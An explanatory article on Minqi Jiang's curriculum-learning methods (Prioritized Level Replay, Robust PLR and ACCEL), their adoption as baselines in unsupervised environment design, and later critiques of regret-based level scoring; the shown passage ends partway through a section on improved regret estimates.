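# Minqi Jiang's influence on curriculum learning and open-endedness research

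## How do PLR, Robust PLR and ACCEL work, and what was Jiang's part in them?

Minqi Jiang is a machine-learning researcher who works on curriculum learning (which tasks a learning system should practise, and in what order) and open-endedness (systems that keep producing new challenges with no fixed end point). As a doctoral student at University College London, jointly affiliated with Meta's AI research lab, Jiang helped develop three methods for choosing an agent's training environments: Prioritized Level Replay (PLR, 2021), Robust PLR (2021) and ACCEL (2022).

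Jiang was first author of the PLR paper, *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021), written with his doctoral advisers, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel. He and Michael Dennis, of UC Berkeley, were joint first authors of *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), which introduced Robust PLR. The ACCEL paper, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), lists Jiang second, after Jack Parker-Holder, and credits them with equal contribution.

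In his thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), Jiang says he led PLR from the idea to the write-up. For Robust PLR, he says he proposed joining PLR to an existing theory of environment design, and drove the algorithm, the experiments and the writing. For ACCEL, he says he had the initial idea of extending PLR with evolution, and contributed to the code, experiments and text. Dennis and colleagues had set out the environment design theory in 2020, in a paper Jiang did not co-author, and Jiang credits Dennis with introducing him to the decision theory and game theory behind it.

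### Levels, students and regret

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to increase its total reward, called its return. An agent that practises in a single environment often learns little beyond the quirks of that environment, and fails when a few walls are moved.

Researchers therefore train agents on many variants of an environment. Each variant, such as a single maze layout, is called a level. The agent in training is the student, and the process that chooses or builds its levels is the teacher. The simplest teacher draws levels at random, which is called domain randomisation. This works surprisingly often, but many random levels are too easy or too hard for the student to learn from, and the useful levels change as the student improves. Researchers usually judge a teacher by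 its student's zero-shot transfer, which is how well the student does on unseen levels without further training.

In unsupervised environment design (UED), the framework of Dennis and colleagues, a teacher automatically adapts the levels to the student's current abilities. Dennis and colleagues have the teacher maximize regret, which is the best return achievable on a level minus the student's return. If the best possible return in a maze is 0.9 and the student gets 0.2, the regret is 0.7. A teacher rewarded for the student's failures could simply wall off the goal, but a maze with no route to the goal has a regret of 0 because both returns are 0. Regret is also near 0 in a maze the student has mastered. A teacher that maximizes regret therefore favors levels that some policy could solve but the student cannot yet. If teacher and student each play as well as possible against the other, the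 student ends up with a minimax regret policy, one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible.

The best achievable return on an arbitrary level is unknown, so PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, uses a second student to estimate regret. The two students, a "protagonist" and an "antagonist", play the same level, and the estimate is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The teacher is a third neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to build levels that make this difference large. It learns slowly because it receives a reward only after placing all the blocks in a maze.

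### Prioritized Level Replay

PLR began without any of this theory. It needs only a generator that produces levels on request and a way to return to a particular level, which any simulator with numbered random seeds provides. It has no teacher network or second student, and it does not build levels itself.

At the start of each episode, PLR randomly chooses whether the student plays a new level or returns to one it has already seen. In the main experiments, which used a fixed set of training levels, the probability of returning equalled the fraction of the set the student had already visited, so new levels dominated early and replay took over later. Even on a replayed level, the student plays with its current policy and learns from that attempt rather than from recordings of earlier ones. PLR then records the time of the visit and a score meant to estimate how much the student would gain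 from another.

The score comes from the student's errors of prediction. The student carries a value function V, which forecasts from each state how much reward is still to come. After every step one can compare the forecast with what followed:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for a little less. A positive δ means that things went better than the student predicted. The generalised advantage estimate adds up this error and all the later ones in the episode, with weights that shrink at each step by the factor γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1:

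Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

PLR's score is the average magnitude of this quantity over the T steps of the episode, regardless of sign: (1/T) Σₜ |Âₜ|.

Jiang and colleagues hypothesized, but did not prove, that in environments with sparse rewards, the best levels to train on are those where the student predicts its own results badly. The student learns to expect failure on levels far beyond its abilities and success on levels it solves every time, so its predictions are accurate in both cases. The large errors come on levels where it sometimes succeeds. Prioritizing those levels should keep practice at the edge of what the student can do as it improves, without an outside measure of difficulty.

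To turn scores into probabilities, PLR sorts the levels by score and gives the level of rank r a weight of (1/r)^(1/β), where the temperature β sets how steeply the weights fall. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size. But an old score describes an older version of the student. PLR therefore hands a share ρ of the probability to levels in proportion to their staleness, the number of episodes since the last visit:

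P(replay) = (1 − ρ) · P(score) + ρ · P(staleness)

Suppose there are three levels, with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the values that Jiang and colleagues used in their main benchmark.

| Rank by score | Staleness | P(score) | P(staleness) | P(replay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.00002 | 0.6 | 0.060 |

With β this low, the second level's weight is (1/2)¹⁰, about a thousandth of the first's. Almost all of the top level's replay probability therefore comes from its score, while the other two levels depend almost entirely on staleness. The third is more likely to be replayed than the second only because the student has gone longer without playing it. On the benchmark, gains appeared only when the mixture included both score and staleness.

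That benchmark was Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on unseen ones, with 10 runs per game. PLR reached 128% of the test return of an agent that sampled its training levels uniformly. UCB-DrAC, then the leading method, alters the images the agent sees. It reached 130% alone and 176% combined with PLR. The combined result is perhaps the more useful finding, since it suggests that choosing levels and altering images address different weaknesses.

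Much of each average gain comes from a few games, though. PLR made a statistically significant difference on 10 of the 16 games. In BigFish it raised the return from 3.7 to 10.9, which accounts for about 12 of the 28 percentage points of its average gain. In Maze the return stayed at 5.5. Dodgeball, where PLR alone barely helped, accounts for about 32 of the combined method's 76 points.

A smaller experiment in MiniGrid, a family of grid-world puzzles, bears on the hypothesis about the edge of ability. The researchers knew how hard each level was but did not give PLR that information. PLR still shifted probability from easier levels to harder ones during training. On one of the puzzles, a student trained with PLR on 6,000 levels finished ahead of one that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly four billion levels. These experiments had only three or four runs each, and the plotted shift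 towards harder levels comes from a single run for each puzzle.

### Robust PLR

PLR worked, but there was no theory of what sort of student it should produce in the long run. Robust PLR supplied one by treating the method as a game between a student and two teachers. The first teacher, the curator, picks old levels with high regret. The second, the generator, proposes new ones, and in PLR it does so at random. The student tries to maximise its average return over the levels it trains on. A share p of training takes place on the curator's levels, and the remaining 1 − p on random ones. PAIRED fits the same framework as a generator with no curator.

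Jiang and colleagues asked what happens at a Nash equilibrium of this game, a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. They proved that the student's worst-case regret then exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. Take returns between 0 and 1. If half of the training uses selected levels, the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, which says nothing, since regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. With p = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, which is informative. With p = 1 the gap disappears.

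A constructed example in the same paper shows that the gap is at least partly real, not just an artefact of a loose proof. The example has two critical levels and a great many ordinary ones. Each critical level has a specialist policy that earns 1 on it and nothing anywhere else. Choosing between the specialists with equal probability limits worst-case regret to 0.5. There are also two compromise policies, which earn a modest return on the ordinary levels. With p = 0.5, half of training uses random levels, and the return on ordinary levels is just enough to make the compromise policies the student's better choice, which raises its worst-case regret to almost 0.75.

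Robust PLR therefore trains the student only on replayed levels. The student still visits new random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them. It learns from less data as a result, which Jiang and colleagues called counterintuitive. The method's symbol, PLR⊥, refers to the blocked updates on new levels.

The second change concerns the score. PLR's original score counts a nasty surprise as much as a pleasant one, and so does not generally correspond to regret. Jiang and colleagues proposed two replacements, which have since become the usual stand-ins:

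Positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max(Âₜ, 0)

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

Positive value loss counts only the cases in which the student did better than it had forecast, because these are thought to reveal room for improvement. It is heavily biased because it depends on the student's current and possibly poor policy. MaxMC reduces this bias by comparing the forecast with R_max, the highest return the student has achieved on that level. Both estimates still depend on the student's own experience. If the student has never solved a solvable maze, R_max is 0 and the forecast is near 0, so MaxMC is near 0 even though the true regret is large.

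The theorem assumes a curator that maximises true regret, but later work found that the stand-ins for regret track it poorly. The theorem also holds only at equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues said they had no proof that training converges to one. The theory therefore gives a reason to prefer Robust PLR to PLR, but it guarantees nothing about any particular trained agent, and the case for using the method in practice rests on experiments.

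The experiments came in two sets, with 10 runs per method in each. In the first, students trained on 15×15 mazes, seeing only a 7×7 patch, and were then tested on eight types of harder maze. In the second, students learned to drive on random closed tracks and were then tested on replicas of 20 Formula 1 circuits, whose shapes the training generator could not have produced. "PAIRED with replay" is REPAIRED, a hybrid from the same paper.

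| Method | Mean share of test mazes solved | Mean return on Formula 1 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |

The driving result is the stronger of the two. Robust PLR beat PLR by a wide and statistically significant margin with half as many policy updates. It also beat the score of 477 set by AttentionAgent, an earlier system trained on several hundred times as much experience, although AttentionAgent had only a single run and still did better on 10 of the 20 tracks. PAIRED collapsed because its teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and eventually the protagonist could not drive even the easy original course.

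In the maze experiments, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 after equal amounts of experience is within the margin of error. It becomes significant when Robust PLR trains for twice as long, so that both methods make the same number of updates; its score is then 0.7. The table's figures come from mazes with at most 25 blocks. When Jiang and colleagues allowed 50, random mazes were already intricate enough to teach the student well, and domain randomisation did about as well as the replay methods. That was a fair reason to use 25 blocks for the main comparison, but the 50-block result means that the advantage of selecting levels depends on random levels being mostly uninformative.

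### ACCEL

Robust PLR can only choose from the levels its random generator produces. In a large space of possible levels, the generator may almost never produce one at the edge of a capable student's abilities, and because it makes each level from scratch, it doesn't preserve what was good about earlier ones. ACCEL ("Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels") adds mutation to Robust PLR.

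After the student has trained on a replayed level, the algorithm makes a few small random changes to a copy, such as adding or removing a block in a maze or moving the goal. The student plays the edited copy without learning from it. If the copy's estimated regret is high enough, it joins the stock of levels for replay, and the algorithm may edit it again. In the standard maze version, the levels start as empty rooms, and after dozens of edits the stock contains mazes with long, winding routes. Because the student still trains only on selected levels, the equilibrium guarantee still applies, with the same gaps.

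ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so that the neighbours of a useful level are likely to be useful too. This isn't obviously true, because adding a single block can seal off a goal and take the regret from high to zero. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not test this assumption directly, but they did test whether the gains came from editing. When they replaced each edit with an extra random level, the average share of test mazes solved fell from 0.79 to 0.58. When they used a trained network to make the edits, the score was 0.74, no better than with random edits.

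In the main maze comparison, ACCEL's students succeeded in 90% of attempts across 12 test environments, compared with 71% for Robust PLR (called just "PLR" in the ACCEL paper). The researchers then tested the same students, which had trained on 15×15 grids, on 51×51 mazes. ACCEL's students reached the goal 53% of the time and Robust PLR's 25%, while students from the other methods failed. On 101×101 mazes, the rates were 8% and 4%. All these results come from five training runs per method.

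The other main test was BipedalWalker, in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground with stumps and pits. This allowed a comparison with POET, a 2019 method by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley that was the main inspiration for ACCEL's use of evolution. POET evolves a population of terrains, each paired with its own agent, and uses hand-set limits to discard terrains that are too easy or too hard. ACCEL trains a single student and filters terrains by estimated regret.

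Parker-Holder and colleagues borrowed POET's definition of an extremely challenging terrain, which requires high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground together. Over 10 runs of 1,000 episodes each, ACCEL's students crossed such terrain 12% of the time and Robust PLR's 1%. On six specific terrains that POET's agents had solved, ACCEL's average success ranged from roughly zero to 12%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ACCEL, because a POET agent had to solve one fixed version of its terrain, while ACCEL's students faced a new random version each time. ACCEL's students were also generalists, while POET's agents specialized in particular terrains. Parker-Holder and colleagues conceded that POET's agents may well solve terrains that theirs cannot.

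ACCEL's clearest advantage over POET is that it needs much less training experience, though exactly how much less is uncertain. The ACCEL paper's introduction gives the amount as less than 0.05% of POET's, while its experimental section gives less than 0.5%, for a run of 2.07 billion steps. Less than 0.5% is the safer figure to quote, since it holds if either is right.

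## How did the three methods become standard baselines?

A method is a standard baseline when researchers, including those with no tie to its inventors, compare new work against it by default. Within unsupervised environment design, Robust PLR and ACCEL meet this definition. The original PLR is harder to track because some authors write "PLR" when they mean the robust version. The methods became baselines in large part because anyone could download working versions of the competing methods, along with mazes to test them on, and Jiang later made the methods far quicker to run.

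### Shared code

The open-source code for Robust PLR, called dcd after the paper's "dual curriculum design" framework, also contains PAIRED and ACCEL. Most of the methods share one training script, and a few settings switch between domain randomisation, PLR, Robust PLR and ACCEL. A newcomer with an idea for a better way to score levels could change only that part and test the result on the same mazes as everyone else. *TRACED* (2025), which proposes a new estimate of regret, still used the dcd versions of domain randomisation, Robust PLR and ACCEL in its experiments.

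Training with dcd was slow. One run of Robust PLR took 119 hours, so ten runs, a common number in this literature, would occupy a single graphics card for about 50 days. In *minimax*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) rewrote the methods in JAX, a programming library that let them run the whole training loop, including the mazes, on the graphics card. This cut a Robust PLR run to 5 hours and an ACCEL run from 104 hours to 4. Jiang led the project, wrote the *minimax* library and ran the experiments. Grefenstette first suggested handling new and replayed levels at the same time, which reduced the time for both methods to about 3 hours.

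The advertised speed-up of more than 120 times comes from PAIRED, which went from 426 hours to 3 after Jiang and colleagues also replaced the usual policy network, an LSTM, with a newer kind of sequence model called S5. With the LSTM, PAIRED took 7 hours, a speed-up of 62 times. Robust PLR and ACCEL, also with the LSTM, ran 26 and 24 times faster, which cut their running time from most of a week to an afternoon.

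*JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) reimplemented the same methods, mostly as single files that researchers can read and modify. Its runs of Robust PLR and ACCEL took about an hour each, though on different hardware. JaxUED is useful as a check on the earlier code, but it is weak evidence of adoption by outsiders, because its authors worked at Oxford and Foerster had co-written both the Robust PLR and ACCEL papers.

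### ACCEL's lead on mazes

Comparing several implementations on the same set of mazes shows how much the results depend on the code. The figures below are mean shares of test mazes solved.

| Codebase | Robust PLR | ACCEL | ACCEL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| dcd | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| minimax | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| minimax with S5 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| JaxUED | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.06 |

ACCEL's lead was 19 percentage points in the ACCEL paper's main maze comparison, much larger than in any of these comparisons. The original result may still be correct, because the test mazes and training settings differ, but a lead that large doesn't seem to hold across setups. The 4-point lead in dcd is roughly two and a half standard errors, judging by the reported spread between runs, so it probably reflects a real difference. The 6-point lead in JaxUED is less certain because Robust PLR's results varied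 more from run to run. Still, ACCEL is ahead in all four rows.

Part of ACCEL's lead may also come from extra practice. Coward and colleagues point out that earlier codebases count a round of replay and the mutation round that follows it as a single update, so ACCEL takes more steps than Robust PLR over the same number of updates.

Robust PLR's score ranges from 0.66 to 0.71, depending on the codebase and the policy network. That spread is about the size of ACCEL's lead over it, so a researcher who copies a baseline's score from an older paper instead of running the baseline could easily mistake a difference in code for progress.

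Domain randomisation varied even more. It solved 0.62 of the mazes in dcd and 0.55 in minimax, but 0.69 in JaxUED, about level with the replay methods. With at most 25 walls per training maze, it scored 0.54 and Robust PLR scored 0.46, the reverse of their order in the Robust PLR paper. Coward and colleagues call this lead significant, but on these figures it looks closer to a tie, since individual runs vary by more than the gap.

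One possible cause is that Coward and colleagues wrote domain randomisation as a separate program that carries unfinished episodes over into the next round of training, whereas a program built around PLR's loop discards them. They did not isolate the effect of this choice. If it does explain the improvement, part of the advantage that earlier papers credited to level selection came from comparing against a weak version of domain randomisation, the simplest baseline.

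### Who compares against them

The earliest follow-ups came from the original researchers and their collaborators. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) aimed to repair PAIRED, and *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) moved from single agents to competitive games. Two later papers are connected to this group through Foerster. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) addressed convergence, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new generator and a new estimate of regret.

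Two papers are better evidence of adoption because they share no author with the PLR, Robust PLR or ACCEL papers. You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents to cooperate with people. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested the methods on simulated four-legged robots. In the table, SFL stands for Sampling for Learnability, a 2024 method by Rutherford and colleagues that favours levels the student solves about half the time.

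| Paper | Group | Baselines | Test domain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediratta and colleagues, 2023 | Meta, UCL, Oxford, Berkeley, NYU | PAIRED, Robust PLR, ACCEL | Mazes, car racing, BipedalWalker | Level generator |
| Samvelyan and colleagues, 2023 | Meta, UCL, Berkeley, Oxford | Domain randomisation, Robust PLR | LaserTag, two-car racing | Number of agents |
| Monette and colleagues, 2025 | UC Irvine, Oxford | Domain randomisation, PLR, SFL | MiniGrid, XLand-MiniGrid, Craftax | Objective and score |
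| You and colleagues, 2025 | Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology | Domain randomisation, Robust PLR, MAESTRO | Overcooked-AI | Score, for cooperative play |
| Mead and colleagues, 2026 | Oxford | PLR, ACCEL, SFL | Grid mazes, some with keys and doors | Level generator and score |
| Gilewicz and colleagues, 2026 | Wrocław University of Science and Technology, Machinekind | Domain randomisation, PAIRED, Robust PLR, ACCEL, SFL | Five simulated four-legged robots | Test domain |

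Six papers cannot show what share of the field runs these baselines. Citation counts would not show it either, because a passing mention adds as much to the count as a full experimental comparison. For instance, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the MAESTRO paper's summary of PLR almost word for word, and a citation index counts both, although the second summary adds no new use of the method.

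In 2023, Dennis, one of PAIRED's inventors, worked with Mediratta and colleagues to improve it, treating Robust PLR and ACCEL as the state of the art to match. They gave the teacher and both students a bonus for varied behaviour, to stop the teacher settling on a few designs, and trained the protagonist to copy the antagonist. In mazes with 25 blocks, the two changes together raised PAIRED's mean solved rate from 0.24 to 0.59, compared with 0.64 for Robust PLR. The best combination of changes depended on the domain. A version in which the students copied each other beat Robust PLR on the Formula 1 tracks but had a mean solved rate of only 0.39 in the mazes.

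### From mazes to opponents and partners

MAESTRO, by Samvelyan and colleagues, extended level replay to two-player zero-sum games, where a level's difficulty depends on the opponent. For example, an arena with nowhere to hide is hard against a player who attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be harder against a defensive one. MAESTRO uses frozen earlier copies of the student as opponents and keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each. It usually picks the opponent whose store contains the highest regret, but always gives the others a small chance. It then replays a level from the chosen opponent's store or tries a new one. As in Robust PLR, the student learns only from replayed levels.

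A worked example in the paper shows why the level and opponent have to be chosen together. Choosing each separately by highest average regret gives a pairing with a regret of 0.4. The best pairing has a regret of 0.6 and includes neither that level nor that opponent.

For baselines, Samvelyan, Jiang and six colleagues combined domain randomisation and Robust PLR with each of three established ways of choosing opponents. MAESTRO's agents did better than all six combinations in round-robin tournaments, both in LaserTag, a grid-based shooting game, and in two-car racing on the Formula 1 tracks. In the racing game, the Robust PLR combinations also beat the domain randomisation ones, so selecting levels helped even without matching them to opponents.

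You et al. adapted this design to cooperation and concluded that regret was the wrong score for it. Their agent plays Overcooked-AI, a kitchen game in which both players receive the same rewards. They kept MAESTRO's separate stores and PLR's mixture of score and staleness, but prioritised the layouts and partners with the lowest return. Their agent outperformed MAESTRO, Robust PLR and domain randomisation on all five unseen layouts when paired with a simulated human, and on four of the five when paired with 20 human participants. Replacing regret with return also improved Robust PLR in this game.

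These results come from only three training runs per method. Selecting levels for low return is also risky, because an impossible level has the lowest return of all. You and colleagues reduced this risk by checking beforehand that players could reach the equipment in each of their 6,000 training layouts, but they concede that the method still tends to select combinations too hard to learn from. Regret was meant to prevent that, so the experiment gives good reason to doubt the usual regret estimates in cooperative games, but weaker reason to prefer return wherever unsolvable levels are common.

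### A guarantee about training

Robust PLR's theorem describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one. Monette and colleagues addressed this gap by making the teacher a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed set, and adjusting them by gradient steps. Student and teacher play the game

min over x, max over y: Σᵢ yᵢsᵢ(x) + αH(y)

Here x is the student's network parameters, yᵢ is the probability of training on level i, and sᵢ(x) is that level's score, such as the student's regret. H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is larger when the teacher spreads them over many levels, and α sets its weight. The entropy term gives the teacher exactly one best response to each student, and that response changes smoothly as the student learns. Without the term, the teacher could put all the probability on the highest-scoring level and jump to another after a tiny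 change in the student.

Monette and colleagues proved that if the teacher also adapts much faster than the student, training finds a policy that small parameter changes can barely improve against the teacher's best reply. The guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the final one. It is also local, so a quite different policy might have lower worst-case regret.

The working version of the algorithm departs from the proof. It usually swaps new levels into the set during training, and in some experiments it scores levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. The proof doesn't cover that score, but the clearest gain over earlier methods depended on it. That gain came in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world tasks. On MiniGrid mazes, where the researchers could calculate true regret, scoring levels by regret produced more robust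 agents than scoring them by learnability.

### An outside test on robots

The study by Gilewicz and colleagues is the broadest of the six comparison studies. They ran 14 curricula on five robots, for a total of 350 training runs, and named minimax and JaxUED as the reference implementations of the UED methods. No method was among the best on every robot and set of levels. ACCEL was in the leading group in 11 of 20 comparisons, and a curriculum from robotics practice was in it in 13. Domain randomisation over the full range of terrain was never in the leading group.

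ACCEL, which had only a slight lead over Robust PLR on mazes, also had a higher mean success rate on all five robots, both on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on types of terrain absent from training. But ACCEL started from easy levels and Robust PLR did not. Training on random easy levels, with no selection, gave a higher mean than ACCEL on the random terrain for three of the robots. On the unfamiliar terrain, ACCEL did better than random easy levels for all five. An easy start may therefore account for much of ACCEL's lead on random terrain, but not for how well its students transfer to unfamiliar terrain.

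The standard baselines are now changing. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) still uses ACCEL and a variant of it as its main baselines. Monette and colleagues, however, left ACCEL out and included SFL, and *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of machine learning research tasks, builds its environment-design task on SFL's code. Like PLR, SFL draws random levels, scores them and trains on the high scorers, with some random levels mixed in. The main difference is that SFL's score is not an estimate of regret.

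## Do the scores measure regret, and do the usual tests show robustness?

Robust PLR and ACCEL cannot measure regret directly, so they rank levels by an estimate of it, either positive value loss or MaxMC. Most researchers in the field took these estimates to be sound until *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested them. The criticism came partly from the original group, since Foerster co-wrote the paper.

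### What the scores track

The test used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to drive past obstacles to a goal. Rutherford and colleagues had found that with four robots on the map, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomisation. To find out why, they ran a single-robot agent trained with PLR and MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them in ten equal bins by success rate. They ran the agent on those levels again and calculated MaxMC, positive value loss and learnability for each. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it always or never succeeds.

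MaxMC did not correlate with learnability. Its correlation with success rate was 0.61, which Rutherford and colleagues call slight, though it is fairly strong by most standards. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability and at 0.51 with success rate, and it was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. Both correlations with success rate have the wrong sign for an estimate of regret, because regret falls as success rises on a solvable level. The agent succeeds at least occasionally in nine of the ten bins, so the levels in those bins are solvable.

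An invented example, ignoring discounting, shows how a mastered level can score higher than one the student often fails. Suppose solving a level gives a reward of 1 and failing gives 0. The student solves level A every time but underestimates its value at 0.4, so MaxMC is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. It solves level B half the time and correctly values it at 0.5, so MaxMC is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. PLR would rank A above B, although A's true regret is 0 and B's is 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that errors like this explain their results, because a robot that sees only its surroundings has trouble predicting whether it will succeed.

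Agents had also mastered most of the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored for replay. These figures are averages over training, from three runs per method.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Stored by PLR, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Stored by ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Random, no selection | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Selected by SFL | 0.22 | 0.59 |

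By this measure, PLR's stored levels were hardly more useful than random ones.

The correlations come from one agent in one simulator, and the error can also go in the opposite direction. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) found that in Kinetix, a large space of generated physics tasks, PLR kept giving high priority to complex levels that the student rarely solved and that had low learnability. The paper suggests that the problem comes partly from the student, whose value forecasts for the most complex tasks became much worse at ranking outcomes as training went on. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it learns values, while leaving PLR's selection rule alone, improved the forecasts' ranking of outcomes and raised the solve rate. This fits the suspicion about poor forecasts, since both usual scores depend on them.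 But the same changes also helped SFL, which doesn't use value forecasts to choose levels, so better scores can't fully explain the improvement.

### Training on levels the student sometimes solves

SFL, the remedy that Rutherford and colleagues proposed, measures success directly. With its default settings, it draws 5,000 random levels, plays each for 2,000 steps with the current policy, and calculates the level's learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of each training batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones. Then it discards the selected levels and starts again. In JaxNav, training on the selected levels alone worked better than mixing in random ones.

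Tzannetos and colleagues had already shown, for two simple learning settings, that picking the level with the highest value of this score, p(1 − p), gives the largest expected improvement at each step. Roughly, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the learner something to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the learner can still improve.

Rutherford and colleagues tested SFL in four settings: JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four, MiniGrid mazes and XLand-MiniGrid. SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation in all four, and ACCEL in the first three. ACCEL has nothing to edit in XLand-MiniGrid because the tasks there come from a fixed database.

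With one robot, the gains came from a small minority of levels. Out of 10,000 random solvable levels, SFL's agents reached a 90% solve rate on 206 levels where agents trained with PLR and MaxMC did not, and the reverse was true of 34. Against domain randomisation, the counts were 442 and 31.

To test whether the fault lay in regret itself or only in the estimates, Rutherford and colleagues replaced learnability in SFL with 1 − p and sampled only solvable levels, where 1 − p is close to true regret. This "oracle" matched SFL. In the same level-by-level comparison, the oracle's agents did better on 199 levels and SFL's on 161. The oracle's agents also reliably solved 27 of the 28 levels that SFL's agents almost never solved, perhaps because learnability is zero until the student has succeeded at least once. These JaxNav results are evidence against the estimates more than against regret itself.

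The oracle is not a usable method, though. Without the filter for solvable levels, it did badly because it chose impossible ones. In XLand-MiniGrid, a similar score that ignored levels with no successes did clearly worse than learnability. A cruder rule that treated all levels with both successes and failures as equally good still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-MiniGrid, though by less than SFL did. A good part of SFL's advantage therefore seems to come just from leaving out mastered and hopeless levels.

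SFL's main drawback is the extra play it needs to score levels. In JaxNav, each round of scoring takes 10 million steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. The scoring added little time because the simulator runs thousands of levels at once on a graphics card and scoring involves no learning. A full run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR. On a slow simulator, scoring could take too long to be practical.

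SFL also applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. If a coin toss decided the outcome of a level, p would stay at 0.5 and learnability at its maximum, even though the student had nothing left to learn. For tasks with graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the student's returns instead.

### When exact regret stalls learning

Better estimates would not remove every problem, because maximising exact regret can also stall learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) argues this point. Jiang and Dennis, who helped develop the theory, were among the paper's co-authors.

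Beukman and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm, where the student cannot see which arm it is. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for choosing the wrong arm. A policy with access to the layout would get 1, but the student can only guess, so it averages 0. Its regret is therefore 1, and training cannot lower it. The paper calls this irreducible regret.

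If a teacher that maximises regret can also choose ordinary mazes with rewards of at most 0.9, it keeps choosing the T-mazes, because even a student that has learned nothing about ordinary mazes has a regret of at most 0.9 on them. The student already has the smallest possible worst-case regret, so the minimax guarantee holds, but it may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains the student in rounds. The first round is ordinary training until the student reaches a minimax regret policy. ReMiDi then fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels used so far, and maximises regret again over the remaining levels that the student can tell apart from them. Each further round covers fewer levels. Beukman and colleagues proved that a new round keeps the original worst-case bound and never raises the worst-case regret on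 the levels not yet covered. Like Robust PLR's guarantee, this holds only at equilibrium.

In one experiment, the student had to pull the right one of 64 levers. Some levels showed the answer, and others hid it and multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the levels with hidden answers, and its student performed no better than chance even when it could see the right lever. ReMiDi's student was always right when it could see the answer. When the answer was hidden, both students could only guess, and each was right about one time in 64. In a robotics test where some levels demanded an arbitrary action that the student couldn't know, a simulated four-legged robot earned 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with Robust PLR.

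Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to contain irreducible regret, and they concede that it has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One policy can often do well on every level, and the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate to concentrate training on irreducible regret. The problem may therefore become more common as estimates improve. ReMiDi is not yet practical because it needs to know in advance which sequences of observations could occur on which levels.

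### Better estimates of regret

Other researchers have kept regret as the target and tried to estimate it more accurately. *TRACED* keeps ACCEL's training loop but adds two terms to positive value loss. The first is the average error, over an episode, of a separate network that learns to predict what follows each action. A larger error raises the level's score, on the grounds that regret depends on future states as well as on the accuracy of value forecasts. The second term, co-learnability, measures how far the estimated difficulty of the next replayed levels falls after the student trains on a given level, and so favours levels that seem to help the student with others.

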